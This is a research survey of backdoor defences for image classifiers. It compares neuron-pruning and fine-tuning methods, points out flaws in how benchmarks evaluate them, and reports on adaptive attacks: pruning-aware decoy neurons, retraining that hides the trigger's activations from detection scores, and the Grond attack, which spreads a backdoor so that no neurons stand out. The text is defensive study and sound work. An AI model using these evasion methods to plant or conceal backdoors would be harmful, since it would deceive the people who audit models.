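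A more thorough search for the worst disturbance does not always improve the choice of neurons to prune. Wu and Wang tested this on a backdoor that blends random noise into the image. With one search step per round, they pruned 233 neurons and the attack success rate was 0.46%. With ten steps, they pruned 296 neurons, but the attack still succeeded 31.34% of the time. They suggest that at ε = 0.4 a thorough search makes too many neurons look suspicious. At ε = 0.1, extra steps helped. If sensitivity distinguished backdoor neurons from others, a more accurate search should not make the selection worse. Wu and Wang also conjecture that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, since clean networks have sensitive neurons too.

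The threshold of 0.2 comes from experiments with known triggers. Wu and Wang plotted clean accuracy and attack success for four network designs and found that thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 worked for all of them. One design needed an ε below 0.4 because training did not converge at that value. They recommend tuning the settings on a backdoor the defender plants, which helps only if the unknown backdoor behaves similarly.

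The choice of layer also matters. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, pruning 2 neurons in a convolutional layer brought the attack success rate below 1%. Pruning 150 of the 512 neurons in a later layer instead brought the rate down to 4.42% and reduced clean accuracy by nearly 7 points. Pruning either of two different sets of neurons can therefore largely disable the same backdoor.

### Weights alone

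Zheng and colleagues need no images at all. They reason that a trigger is a small change to an image that has a large effect, so the neurons that detect it must be unusually sensitive to their input. The Lipschitz constant of a function g measures this kind of sensitivity. It is the smallest L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Computing it exactly for a neuron deep inside a network is hard, but an upper bound follows from the weights:

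U_k = ‖w_k‖ · σ(W^(l−1)) · … · σ(W^(1))

The first factor is the size of the neuron's own weights, and each σ is the most that an earlier layer can stretch a vector. All neurons in a layer share the same earlier layers, so ranking them within the layer requires only their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues first fold any batch normalization into the filter's weights. They then arrange those weights as a matrix and score the channel by σ(W_k), the most that the matrix can stretch a vector.

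They prune a neuron when

σ(W_k) > mean + u × standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation come from the scores in its own layer. They use u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes. The method took them 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

This cut-off builds in the assumption that only a few neurons in each layer carry the backdoor. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + u²) of the numbers in any list can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean, so the rule can never prune more than 10% of a layer with u = 3, or 3.8% with u = 5. If an attacker spread the backdoor evenly over a fifth of a layer, the rule would miss at least half of those neurons. It can also prune neurons in a network with no backdoor, if a few of them happen to have large weights.

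Setting u is easier with the trigger than without it. Zheng and colleagues measured attack success and clean accuracy at different values of u, which a defender with no images could not do. They found that 3 to 4 worked for most network designs, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9.

The main evidence for the score is a layer-by-layer scatter plot for a BadNets backdoor. Zheng and colleagues report a strong correlation between the bound and trigger-activated change but give no coefficient. In some layers, a few neurons had extremely high trigger-activated change, and most of those also had abnormally high bounds. Iwahana and colleagues, however, say that this and other earlier scores often agree poorly with trigger-activated change. Both could be right, since two scores can pick out the same extreme neurons but rank the rest differently.

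Even perfect agreement would not establish whether the neurons are true causes. The score uses a neuron's incoming weights, so c's outgoing weight of zero does not lower its score. If c responds strongly because its incoming weights are large, it will rank above a and b on this score too.

### Unlearning the ordinary task

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (2023) damages the network before looking for suspects. As Li and colleagues describe it, the defender first trains the network to get clean images wrong, adjusting its individual weights to increase the clean loss:

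max over θ of L(clean images; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. She then learns a mask for each neuron that brings clean accuracy back, much as in Adversarial Neuron Pruning, and this recovery stage exposes the neurons to prune.

Li and colleagues think the unlearning shrinks the weights that serve the ordinary task, so the backdoor neurons become relatively stronger. If those neurons now push clean images towards the target class, turning them down would quickly recover accuracy. Li and colleagues also argue that the method exposes backdoor neurons that Adversarial Neuron Pruning misses, because a disturbance can raise the loss through only a few neurons, while unlearning affects most of the network.

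The recovery stage does intervene on neurons, but in a network that has lost much of its ability. A neuron that causes errors there might do little in the original network, where other neurons outweigh it. The defender also judges each mask by the network's accuracy on clean inputs. This shows which neurons interfere with the ordinary task in the damaged network, but the defender still has to infer which ones respond to the trigger.

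Li and colleagues add the size of the weights to this idea in their method, Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning. Networks usually train with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights that contribute little to the task, so neurons with large weights tend to matter more. A backdoor neuron should break this pattern because it has extra weight for a task that clean images never involve. In their plots, most backdoor neurons did have larger weights than clean neurons with the same clean loss change.

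The method needs clean images, about 1% of the training set in their experiments, as well as the weights. It has three stages:

- Suppress the ordinary task: max over θ of [L(θ) − μ‖θ‖²]. This exposes backdoor neurons whose weights are too small to stand out.
- In the suppressed network, learn masks between 0 and 1: min over m of [L + λ Σ m_k‖w_k‖]. The penalty turns down neurons with large weights unless clean accuracy needs them.
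- In the original network, learn masks between 1 and 2: min over m of [L − λ Σ m_k‖w_k‖]. This raises the masks of neurons that are important for clean accuracy.

L is the loss on clean images throughout, and μ and λ set the strength of the weight terms. Li and colleagues add the two masks for each neuron and prune the neurons with the lowest totals. In their experiments, they adjusted the threshold to remove exactly 30 neurons from each model. This would also remove 30 neurons from a clean network, so a defender needs to know beforehand whether the network has a backdoor.

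To check whether a network is backdoored, defenders can rank its neurons by the size of their weights and by an estimate of their clean loss change, then compare how well the two rankings agree before and after suppression. They classify the network as backdoored if the agreement falls to a fifth of its original level or less. This classification was right 98% of the time across six attacks.

The masks between 1 and 2 make the method better at repair but worse at identifying causes. They protect a hybrid neuron from pruning when the ordinary task depends on it, even if the backdoor depends on it just as much.

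### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

Iwahana and colleagues return to trigger-activated change and try to recover it without the trigger. They work in the last hidden layer, where everything the trigger did earlier in the network has to show up if it is to affect the answer. For each class k they look for the smallest shift s that moves every clean image into that class:

minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)·(s + h_i) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

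Here h_i is the layer's output on image i, and w_j holds the weights leading from the layer to class j. Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j. For a given j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so ten classes need nine constraints however many images there are. If some shift satisfies all the constraints, the problem has a single best solution, which standard software finds reliably. Iwahana and colleagues prove that such a shift exists when the layer has enough neurons and the class weights are independent of one another.

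The defender does not know the target class, so she solves the problem for every class and looks for an unusually short shift. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the shortest shift always belonged to the target class and was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the mean length. In a network without a backdoor, the shortest was only 1.48 below. The right cut-off depends on the data. Iwahana and colleagues used 2.0 for CIFAR-10 but raised it to 3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, because the clean network there had a shift 2.45 standard deviations below the mean. The method also assumes that only one class is poisoned.

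They justify looking for the smallest shift by pointing out that attackers keep triggers small to avoid detection. This argument is weak, because a small change in pixels can produce a large change inside the network. Their plot for a CIFAR-10 network is better evidence, because it shows that the reconstructed shift closely tracks the real trigger-activated change.

In the four-neuron example, the reconstructed shift would differ from the real one. If only those neurons can move, the smallest shift that raises the clean margin from −0.5 to 0 is about 0.245 for a and b, 0.049 for d and 0 for c. The real trigger-activated changes are 1, 1, 1 and 5. The reconstruction leaves c unchanged because moving it would make the shift longer without helping the target class. Here the reconstruction is a poor estimate of trigger-activated change but a much better guide to which neurons influence the answer.

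The shift is sufficient for the target class by construction, but so is the corresponding shift for any other class, in clean and backdoored networks alike. The shift's length distinguishes the backdoor. The shift also does not show that the trigger needs a particular neuron, because the trigger may reach the target class through a longer shift.

Iwahana and colleagues do not end up pruning. They fine-tune the network with the loss

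L(clean images) + β L(clean images with the shift added)

and keep the true labels in both terms, so the network learns to give the right answer even after the shift. They tried pruning with the reconstructed values too and found fine-tuning more effective.

### Observing neurons and intervening on them

Defences score neurons by observing their activations, reading their weights, or changing the neurons and measuring the effect. Adding a trigger to an image is also an intervention, but it changes the input and shows only how the neurons respond. Scores based on changing neurons are better evidence of causation, although most of these methods change many neurons at once.

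Without the trigger, a defender cannot test whether a neuron is necessary for the backdoor. When her scores involve changing neurons, she measures the effect on clean images. This can show that changing several neurons together is sufficient to produce the target class, or that a neuron is not needed for the ordinary task. The second result establishes only half of specificity, because the other half requires a comparison with other removals, which also takes the trigger. The evaluator has the trigger, but she can test necessity only for the whole set of pruned neurons unless she also removes them separately.

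| Score | Needs | Observes or intervenes | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean activation (Liu and colleagues) | Clean images | Observes | No | No | Suggests low harm to the clean task |
| Response to a reconstructed trigger (Neural Cleanse) | Clean images | Observes | No | No | No |
| Trigger-activated change (Zheng and colleagues) | Real trigger | Observes | No | No | No |
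| Channel Lipschitz bound (Zheng and colleagues) | Weights only | Observes | No | No | No |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning masks (Wu and Wang) | Clean images | Intervenes on all neurons together | No | For the joint disturbance only | Harm to the clean task |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning masks | Clean images | Intervenes on a damaged network | No | No | Harm to the clean task |
| Magnitude-based masks (Li and colleagues) | Clean images | Intervenes on damaged and original networks | No | No | Harm to the clean task |
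| Reconstructed trigger-activated change (Iwahana and colleagues) | Clean images | Intervenes on a whole layer | No | For the whole shift, by construction | No |
| Clean and backdoor loss change (Li and colleagues) | Real trigger, clean images | Intervenes on one neuron at a time | Yes, but can miss backups | No | Harm to the clean task, and comparison with other single neurons |

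## What pruning and fine-tuning do to ordinary backdoors

Pruning often disables a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy when the attacker did not plan for pruning. This is good evidence that the backdoor depended on something in the pruned set. Showing that it depended on those particular neurons is harder, because few experiments compare pruning them with pruning other neurons, and many also retrain the rest of the network.

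### Pruning without retraining

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on the face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger and on two other networks. One recognized spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up, so a spoken 3 became a 4. The other sorted traffic signs into three kinds, and a Post-it note on a sign made it misclassify the sign.

Pruning the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active neurons, had roughly three phases. At first neither clean accuracy nor attack success changed. Then attack success fell sharply while clean accuracy held steady, and finally clean accuracy fell too. When pruning stopped at a 4% loss of clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

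Removing many neurons in the first phase left the backdoor working, so the later fall was not simply a result of damaging the layer. But the target class's lead may have been shrinking all along, with the last few removals only pushing it below zero. The removals are also cumulative, so a neuron removed in the second phase may have mattered only because its backups were already gone.

The 35% for traffic signs is the share of its accuracy that the pruned network lost when signs carried the Post-it note, so it is not comparable with the other two figures. A yellow square lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' cleanly trained network by only about 9%, so the pruned network probably kept part of its backdoor.

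Adversarial Neuron Pruning provides broader evidence, and it too leaves the surviving neurons' weights unchanged. Wu and Wang tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images and six kinds of backdoor. The triggers included a checkerboard, blended noise, a striped pattern, and patterns that differed from image to image. After pruning, attack success was below 1% for five of the six and 3.98% for the sixth. The averages over all six were:

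| Defence | Fall in attack success (points) | Fall in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 96.44 | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuning, larger steps | 94.55 | 7.04 |
| Fine-tuning, smaller steps | 85.24 | 3.53 |
| Pruning quiet neurons, then fine-tuning | 76.33 | 2.00 |

Pruning looks most convincing on backdoors that fine-tuning fails to remove. In *TARE*, a preprint from October 2026, Xu, Xu and Zhu audited BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. They counted a backdoor as cleared when attack success was 5% or less. Four of the attacks they ran used triggers that cover the whole image, such as a faint overlay or a fake reflection. On these attacks, three defences that rely on fine-tuning cleared the backdoor in 1 of 69 attempts, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning cleared it in 21 of 23 without retraining.

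One of the three failed defences was fine-pruning, the method from Liu and colleagues that prunes neurons with low activation and then fine-tunes the network. So on the same attacks, removing one set of neurons stopped the backdoor, while removing another usually did not, even after fine-tuning. This is the best evidence here that the choice of neurons matters, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two methods prune different numbers of neurons and fine-pruning normally prunes only the last convolutional layer.

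### Why fine-tuning should fail, and why it sometimes works

Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect fine-tuning alone to fail. Suppose a neuron computes z = w·h + b, outputs a = max(0, z), and adds v·a to a score s in the next layer. Training changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss L:

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂s) · v · h if z > 0, and 0 otherwise

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · a

If the neuron is dormant on every clean image, z is never above zero and a is always zero. Both derivatives are then zero, so training on clean images doesn't change the neuron's incoming or outgoing weights, except through weight decay, which shrinks weights whether or not the neuron is active. Pruning should remove exactly these neurons, which is why Liu and colleagues combined pruning with fine-tuning.

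Their results fit this account for two of the three networks. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, with the same special measure for traffic signs:

| Network | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-tuning barely affected the traffic-sign backdoor and removed less than half of the speech backdoor. Combining it with pruning worked better than either method alone, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. But fine-tuning alone completely removed the face backdoor with no loss of clean accuracy, even though Liu and colleagues had found neurons in that network that only the trigger activated.

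Fine-tuning may still weaken a backdoor that relies on a dormant neuron. The derivatives show that the neuron's own weights stay fixed, but the network's other weights can change. Those changes may stop the trigger from activating the neuron, or they may alter the other signals that the neuron's output must outweigh to change the prediction.

The four-neuron example shows the second possibility. On clean images of the rival class, the margin is −0.5, and the trigger adds 2.2. Further training on clean images favors a larger lead for the correct class, so it might lower the clean margin to −2.5, reducing the loss on those images from 0.47 to 0.08. The triggered margin would then be −2.5 + 2.2 = −0.3, so the backdoor would no longer work. Neurons a and b would still respond to the trigger as before, and their outgoing weights would be unchanged.

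The face result therefore provides little evidence about which neurons carried the backdoor. Pruning and fine-tuning each stopped it on their own, so the 0% after both is not further evidence that the pruned neurons carried it. The traffic-sign result is more informative because fine-tuning alone did almost nothing, so most of the improvement must have come from pruning.

How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Against the blended-noise backdoor, Wu and Wang found that doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the remaining attack success from 47.17% to 10.20%. Xu and colleagues tested 14 CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets backdoors and found that a rate of 0.01 cleared none, 0.02 cleared one, and 0.05 cleared all 14. With large enough steps, a defender can remove these backdoors without selecting any neurons.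 An evaluator who wants to attribute a backdoor's removal to the pruned neurons should therefore run the same fine-tuning on an unpruned copy.

Several later defences modify fine-tuning instead of pruning:

- NAD (Neural Attention Distillation) fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean data, then trains the original to match the copy's intermediate responses.
- I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning) searches for a single change to the input that causes errors on many images, then trains the network to resist it.
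- FT-SAM fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes do not raise the loss much.
- SAU (Shared Adversarial Unlearning) searches for altered images that fool both the original network and the one under repair, then trains the latter to classify them correctly.
- FST (Feature Shift Tuning) pushes the weights of the final classifier away from their original values while it fine-tunes the network.

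These methods can change weights throughout the network, so their success does not show whether any particular neurons caused the backdoor. They are useful here mainly as comparisons for pruning.

### Would other neurons have done as well?

Specificity is hard to establish for Liu and colleagues' method, because attack success fell only after 68% to 82% of the layer was removed. A random choice of that many neurons could easily include the ones the backdoor relied on. If the backdoor needed one particular neuron, removing a random 75% of the layer would stop it 75% of the time. If either neuron in a pair like a and b were enough, the removal would have to include both, which would happen about 56% of the time. If the backdoor needed both neurons, removing either would stop it, which would happen about 94% of the time.

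Pruning the neurons least active on clean images is almost guaranteed to preserve clean accuracy better than random pruning, which would also remove neurons that the ordinary task uses. A comparison with random draws from neurons that are equally inactive on clean images would isolate the backdoor. If most such draws left the backdoor working unless they included certain neurons, the experimenter could begin to say which ones mattered.

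Neither Liu and colleagues' main experiments nor Wu and Wang's include pruning the same number of neurons at random. The closest comparison is a version of Wu and Wang's method that learns masks from clean accuracy alone, which also stopped a BadNets backdoor. Two different rankings therefore identified neurons that the backdoor needed. This weakens the case that the adversarial search is especially good at detecting backdoor neurons, but because neither ranking was random, it doesn't show whether pruning a random set would have worked.

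Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes far fewer neurons, so chance is a less plausible explanation for its success. Against the blended-noise backdoor, it removed 233 of 4,810 neurons, or 4.8%. A random set of that size would include any given neuron 4.8% of the time and both members of a given pair about 0.2% of the time. A random set would be more likely to disable a backdoor that depends on many neurons and fails when it loses any one of them, but then the pruned set would include only some of the causes.

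Removing more neurons does not always weaken a backdoor further. When Wu and Wang trained the masks for only 20 rounds instead of 2,000, pruning the lowest 4% of neurons brought attack success down to 6.28%, but it rose again when they pruned more than 10%. They think the short training had not yet separated the backdoor neurons from the rest, and the effect disappeared with 100 rounds or more. The later removals may have included neurons that suppressed the target class. If so, the 6.28% would reflect both the loss of neurons that carried the backdoor and the balance among those that remained.

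### Deciding where to stop

The defender has to choose a cut-off without knowing how often the attack succeeds, but in some benchmarks the evaluators use that success rate to set the defence's cut-off.

To set the mask threshold for Adversarial Neuron Pruning, BackdoorBench tries a range of values, discards those that change clean accuracy by 10% or more of its original value, and keeps the one that gives the lowest attack success on the test set. A defender could not choose a threshold this way. The problem extends beyond this benchmark. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and identified biased choices of settings as one of the main gaps in how researchers evaluate them.

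Xu and colleagues tested a pruning cut-off that a defender could use. They trained 14 networks with BadNets backdoors and pruned each as far as possible without losing more than two points of clean accuracy on the defender's own images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed the backdoor from only 3 of the 14. The attack still succeeded 51% of the time on average, and 97% of the time in the worst case. Pruning a fixed 20% of the neurons instead removed the backdoor from 5 of 8 networks, but it lowered accuracy by 7.7 points and ruined 2 of them.

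A second test by Xu and colleagues suggests that the method can work even when the threshold is chosen without looking at attack success. They went back to BackdoorBench's own models, kept its 10% accuracy allowance, and chose the highest threshold within it. This cleared all 11 BadNets models, and for each of the eight other attacks it cleared as many models as the benchmark's rule had, including the 21 of 23 with whole-image triggers. On backdoored models, the two rules picked the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs.

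The size of the allowance therefore seems to matter more than access to the trigger. Two points is much stricter than 10%, which is about nine points for these networks. The two sets of models were also trained with different recipes, but Xu and colleagues have some evidence that this was not the main reason for the different results. When they trained three more networks with BackdoorBench's recipe and applied the two-point rule, Adversarial Neuron Pruning pruned nothing and attack success stayed at 90%.

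This is a problem for a defender with a strict accuracy requirement, but it bears less directly on whether the localized neurons cause the backdoor. A ranking can put the backdoor neurons near the top even if the defender stops pruning before reaching enough of them. Wu and Wang's own fixed threshold of 0.2 removed the backdoors and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.47 points, so the accuracy loss also depends on the model and on how the defender sets up the method.

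An experimenter who wants to identify causes can look at attack success, since she planted the trigger for that purpose. But if she tries enough cut-offs and keeps the best one, she may find a set of neurons whose removal breaks the backdoor even if the ranking is poor. To rule this out, she would have to try the same cut-offs on a random ranking and compare the best results. She could also choose the cut-off on one set of triggered images and measure attack success on another.

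### What the same defence does to a network without a backdoor

Papers on these defences usually report how much clean accuracy the backdoored network lost and attribute this loss to removing the backdoor. Xu and colleagues checked this by applying the same defences to control networks without a working backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most of their controls there had ten poisoned images, too few for the backdoor to work. They accepted a control only if the trigger worked less than 5% of the time. Tests with no poisoned images gave similar results.

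The table shows average losses of clean accuracy on BackdoorBench's BadNets models. Each defence cleared the backdoor in all 11 backdoored models.

| Defence | Loss in backdoored models (points) | Loss in never-poisoned controls (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
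| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

The losses in the right-hand column come from networks without a backdoor, so backdoor removal cannot explain them. Because Adversarial Neuron Pruning only prunes, its losses mean that it sometimes removes neurons that the ordinary task uses. A ranking always puts some neurons first, whether or not the network has a backdoor, so the defender cannot tell from the ranking alone which kind of network she has.

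The 2.49-point loss for Adversarial Neuron Pruning underestimates what a defender would lose, because the benchmark again chose the threshold by attack success. In a network without a backdoor, attack success varies only by chance, so this rule often selects a threshold that prunes very little. When Xu and colleagues pruned as much as the allowance permitted, the loss in the controls rose to 6.44 points, about the same as in the backdoored models. A rule like this prunes until the allowance runs out, so the loss mostly reflects the size of the allowance.

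Subtracting one column from the other also doesn't give the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor. The backdoored models started 2.06 points below the controls, and fine-tuning tends to bring networks to a similar accuracy wherever they start. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such a gap using networks that had no backdoor but were slightly less accurate, some because of mislabelled training images and others because of a smaller training set. The gap shifted the result of the subtraction in opposite directions depending on its source, so they report both columns uncorrected.

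A defence can even appear to improve a network. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of BackdoorBench's models for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, but it also raised the accuracy of their never-poisoned controls by 1.99 points. Xu and colleagues traced this to the training schedule. The learning rate was supposed to fall after epoch 100, but training ended there, so fine-tuning was completing the training. When they changed only the schedule, the average effect of three defences on the controls went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Giving BadNets controls the unfinished schedule turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

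This matters for localization because a rise in accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning can suggest that the defence removed only harmful neurons. Of 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on these undertrained models to claim that their defences did not reduce accuracy. Abad and colleagues also criticize the field for poorly reporting how defences behave when there is no attack.

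Neural Cleanse, the defence that reconstructs a trigger, shows a more encouraging difference between backdoored networks and controls. Xu and colleagues' version detected a backdoor in all 14 backdoored networks, identified the right target class each time, and removed every backdoor with a loss of 0.78 points of accuracy. It raised a false alarm on 4 of the 14 controls. When the researchers forced it to repair every control, the average loss was 3.40 points. Their explanation is that a backdoored network has a small real trigger to unlearn, whereas in a clean network the search can find only a large, diffuse pattern. The comparison with controls supports the claim that the defence found something specific to the backdoor, but this was an input pattern, and the repair retrained the network without targeting particular neurons.

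### The same attack after different training

A ranking that identifies the backdoor in one network may miss it in another that learned the same trigger. Xu and colleagues' own BadNets models had the same small corner patch and target class as BackdoorBench's, but fine-tuning at the same settings left an average attack success rate of 36.9% in Xu and colleagues' models, compared with 1.5% in BackdoorBench's.

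Pruning 10% to 95% of the last convolutional layer and then fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor in any of 88 attempts. But pruning 30% or 40% of the neurons across all layers and then fine-tuning removed it from all 14 models. The trigger's effect must therefore have reached the output without the quiet neurons in the last layer. It may have passed through the few active neurons that remained, or through the skip connections in a ResNet, which carry information around a layer.

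Xu and colleagues had trained their models for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, while BackdoorBench used 100 epochs at 0.01. When they trained three new models with BackdoorBench's recipe, pruning the last layer and fine-tuning worked. When they changed only the learning rate, the method failed on all three, although attack success fell to about 12%. They do not claim to know which difference was responsible, and the models trained with BackdoorBench's recipe also started with slightly weaker backdoors.

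Liu and colleagues' idea that backdoors occupy quiet neurons in the last convolutional layer therefore held for some networks but not others, even when the attacker used the same trigger and did not try to avoid pruning. Most of the evidence also comes from small images. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, how well a defence worked varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack.

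## Backdoors that do not sit in the neurons a defence selects

In some ordinary networks, the trigger happens to work without the quiet neurons that a defence prunes first. An attacker who knows how the defence ranks neurons can cause this deliberately. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. They are a harder test of a localization score, because the experimenter can move the backdoor or make it less conspicuous, then check whether the score still locates it.

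### Silent decoys

Liu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on their own pruning defence. The attacker removes the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs and trains the backdoor into the rest. He then restores the dormant neurons, because the user would notice a change to the architecture she specified, and keeps them dormant. The defence therefore prunes these decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact.

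In the face-recognition network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were now dormant with or without the sunglasses, and the same remaining neurons were active in both cases. All the activity was in about 15% of the last convolutional layer in the speech network and 3% in the traffic-sign network. A user who did not prune would have noticed little, because clean accuracy was within half a point of the ordinary backdoored network's for faces and speech, and about three points lower for traffic signs.

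Pruning no longer worked. In face recognition, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail. In speech recognition, clean accuracy and attack success fell together. Pruning had previously reduced attack success to 13% while lowering accuracy by 4%, but the same protection now lowered accuracy by 55%. In traffic sign recognition, attack success stayed high however much accuracy the defender lost.

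The same neuron can serve both tasks because its output is a number, not just on or off. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger could drive an active neuron harder, or could silence neurons that clean images activate. In a variant of the four-neuron example that illustrates the first case, neuron a outputs 2 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones, and the constant in the margin is −2.5. The other three neurons are silent on clean images, so the defence prunes them first. The triggered margin is then −2.5 + 3 = 0.5, and the backdoor still works. Pruning neuron a as well stops the backdoor, but the network may then no longer recognize the target person.

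This backdoor is localized, using at most 16% of the layer on faces, a far smaller share than the defence had to prune to stop the ordinary backdoors. Its neurons are also necessary, since pruning enough of them eventually stops it. But they are not specific to the backdoor, because the ordinary task also depends on them. Even if there are few of them, a score that selects neurons the ordinary task doesn't use will miss them.

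### Whether fine-tuning reaches the shared neurons

Liu and colleagues had an answer to their own attack. Unlike a dormant neuron, a shared neuron is active on clean inputs and receives a gradient, so forcing the backdoor into shared neurons should expose it to fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates, with the special measure for traffic signs as before:

| Network | Ordinary backdoor, fine-tuning alone | Pruning-aware backdoor, no defence | Pruning-aware backdoor, fine-tuning alone | Pruning-aware backdoor, pruning then fine-tuning |
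|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 43.5% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 92.1% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign result fits the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely affected the ordinary backdoor but removed more than half of the one in shared neurons. The face result is inconclusive because fine-tuning removed both backdoors completely. On speech, fine-tuning was slightly less effective against the backdoor in shared neurons than against the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

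Part of the reason may be that letting a gradient update a weight does not determine what happens to the backdoor. The loss on clean data rewards correct answers to clean inputs but does not penalize the response to a trigger. If the network already answers clean inputs correctly, this loss is unlikely to move the weights far.

The last column is also puzzling. On speech, the figure was 52% with fine-tuning alone and 0% with pruning first, yet the pruning should have removed only decoys. A neuron that is inactive on every input doesn't affect the outputs or the gradients, so removing it should make no difference to fine-tuning. Perhaps the defence also pruned some shared neurons, or perhaps fine-tuning changed the earlier layers enough to activate some of the decoys. Either way, this result is poor evidence that fine-tuning works because it reaches the shared neurons.

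Liu and colleagues also concede that their combined defence is not guaranteed to work. An attacker could look for weights from which fine-tuning reaches a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor.

### Hiding the trigger's effect

A score that uses the trigger should be harder to deceive than one based on clean activations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, which scores neuron n by

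|mean output of n on clean images − mean output of n on triggered images|

and prunes the highest scores first. A defender would have to reconstruct the trigger, but Tan and Shokri simply used the real one, a white square in the corner of the image. This makes the score a close relative of trigger-activated change.

In a DenseNet image network trained to recognize German traffic signs, this pruning removed the ordinary backdoor completely and lowered clean accuracy by about 8%. Tan and Shokri then retrained the network to give the same answers with much smaller activations in the neurons that the defence tends to prune. When they ran the defence again, it pruned neurons that the ordinary task needed, and clean accuracy fell sharply. Attack success rose, which they think happened because the backdoor's signal became relatively stronger as the neurons competing with it were removed.

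The trick works because the score depends on the scale of a neuron's output. In the four-neuron example, suppose a outputs 0.1 on triggered images instead of 1, and its outgoing weight is 10 instead of 1. It still adds 1 to the margin, and ablating it still subtracts 1. But its trigger-activated change has dropped from 1 to 0.1, so it now ranks below d, which adds only 0.2. The rescaling changes the score without changing the computation, so the score cannot be measuring a neuron's causal role.

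Tan and Shokri also tested a second version of the attack, which did not target any particular score. They trained an additional network to tell from the hidden activations whether an image contained the trigger, and trained the classifier to defeat it. On VGG, another image network, trained on CIFAR-10, pruning could then remove the backdoor completely only by reducing clean accuracy to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. Evading pruning took about thirty times as much training as evading two defences that filter the training data.

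A backdoored classifier's activations must differ somewhat between clean and triggered images. If both produced the same distribution of activations in a layer, the later layers would give them the target label equally often, about 10% of the time with ten equal classes. Training can at most make the activations of triggered images resemble those of clean images of the target class, and there is some evidence that it did. A clustering defence splits the images labelled as one class into two groups by their activations. Before the attack, it separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.998 (1 is a perfect split and 0 is chance). Afterwards, the index was 0.0006. The attack reduced the separation less in other settings, and the index was still 0.642 on VGG with traffic signs.

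If a layer's activations for triggered images resemble those for the target class, the backdoor may depend largely on the neurons that recognize that class. Pruning them would then harm performance on the ordinary task, as pruning the shared neurons did in the pruning-aware attack.

### A backdoor without prominent neurons

Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tried to defeat many defences at once. They measured trigger-activated change in networks with ordinary backdoors and found that a few neurons had far higher values than the rest. Their attack, Grond, prevents this by repeatedly scoring the neurons during backdoor training with a version of Zheng and colleagues' Lipschitz bound and evening out the outliers. This forces the backdoor to spread across many neurons that don't stand out.

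Grond's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, computed by the attacker to resemble features of the target class. Grond is also a clean-label attack, meaning the attacker adds the trigger only to training images that already belong to the target class and does not change their labels.

Xu and Koffas tested Grond and twelve other attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. The table compares attack success rates for Grond, BadNets and an older clean-label attack. The BTI-DBF(U) defence reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

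| Defence | BadNets | Older clean-label attack | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.04% |
| Fine-pruning | 71.71% | 93.57% | 99.73% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.06% | 24.43% | 94.01% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 49.02% | 0.38% | 87.89% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 13.82% | 33.60% | 85.22% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.96% | 88.52% | 94.28% |
| FT-SAM | 2.84% | 1.91% | 80.07% |
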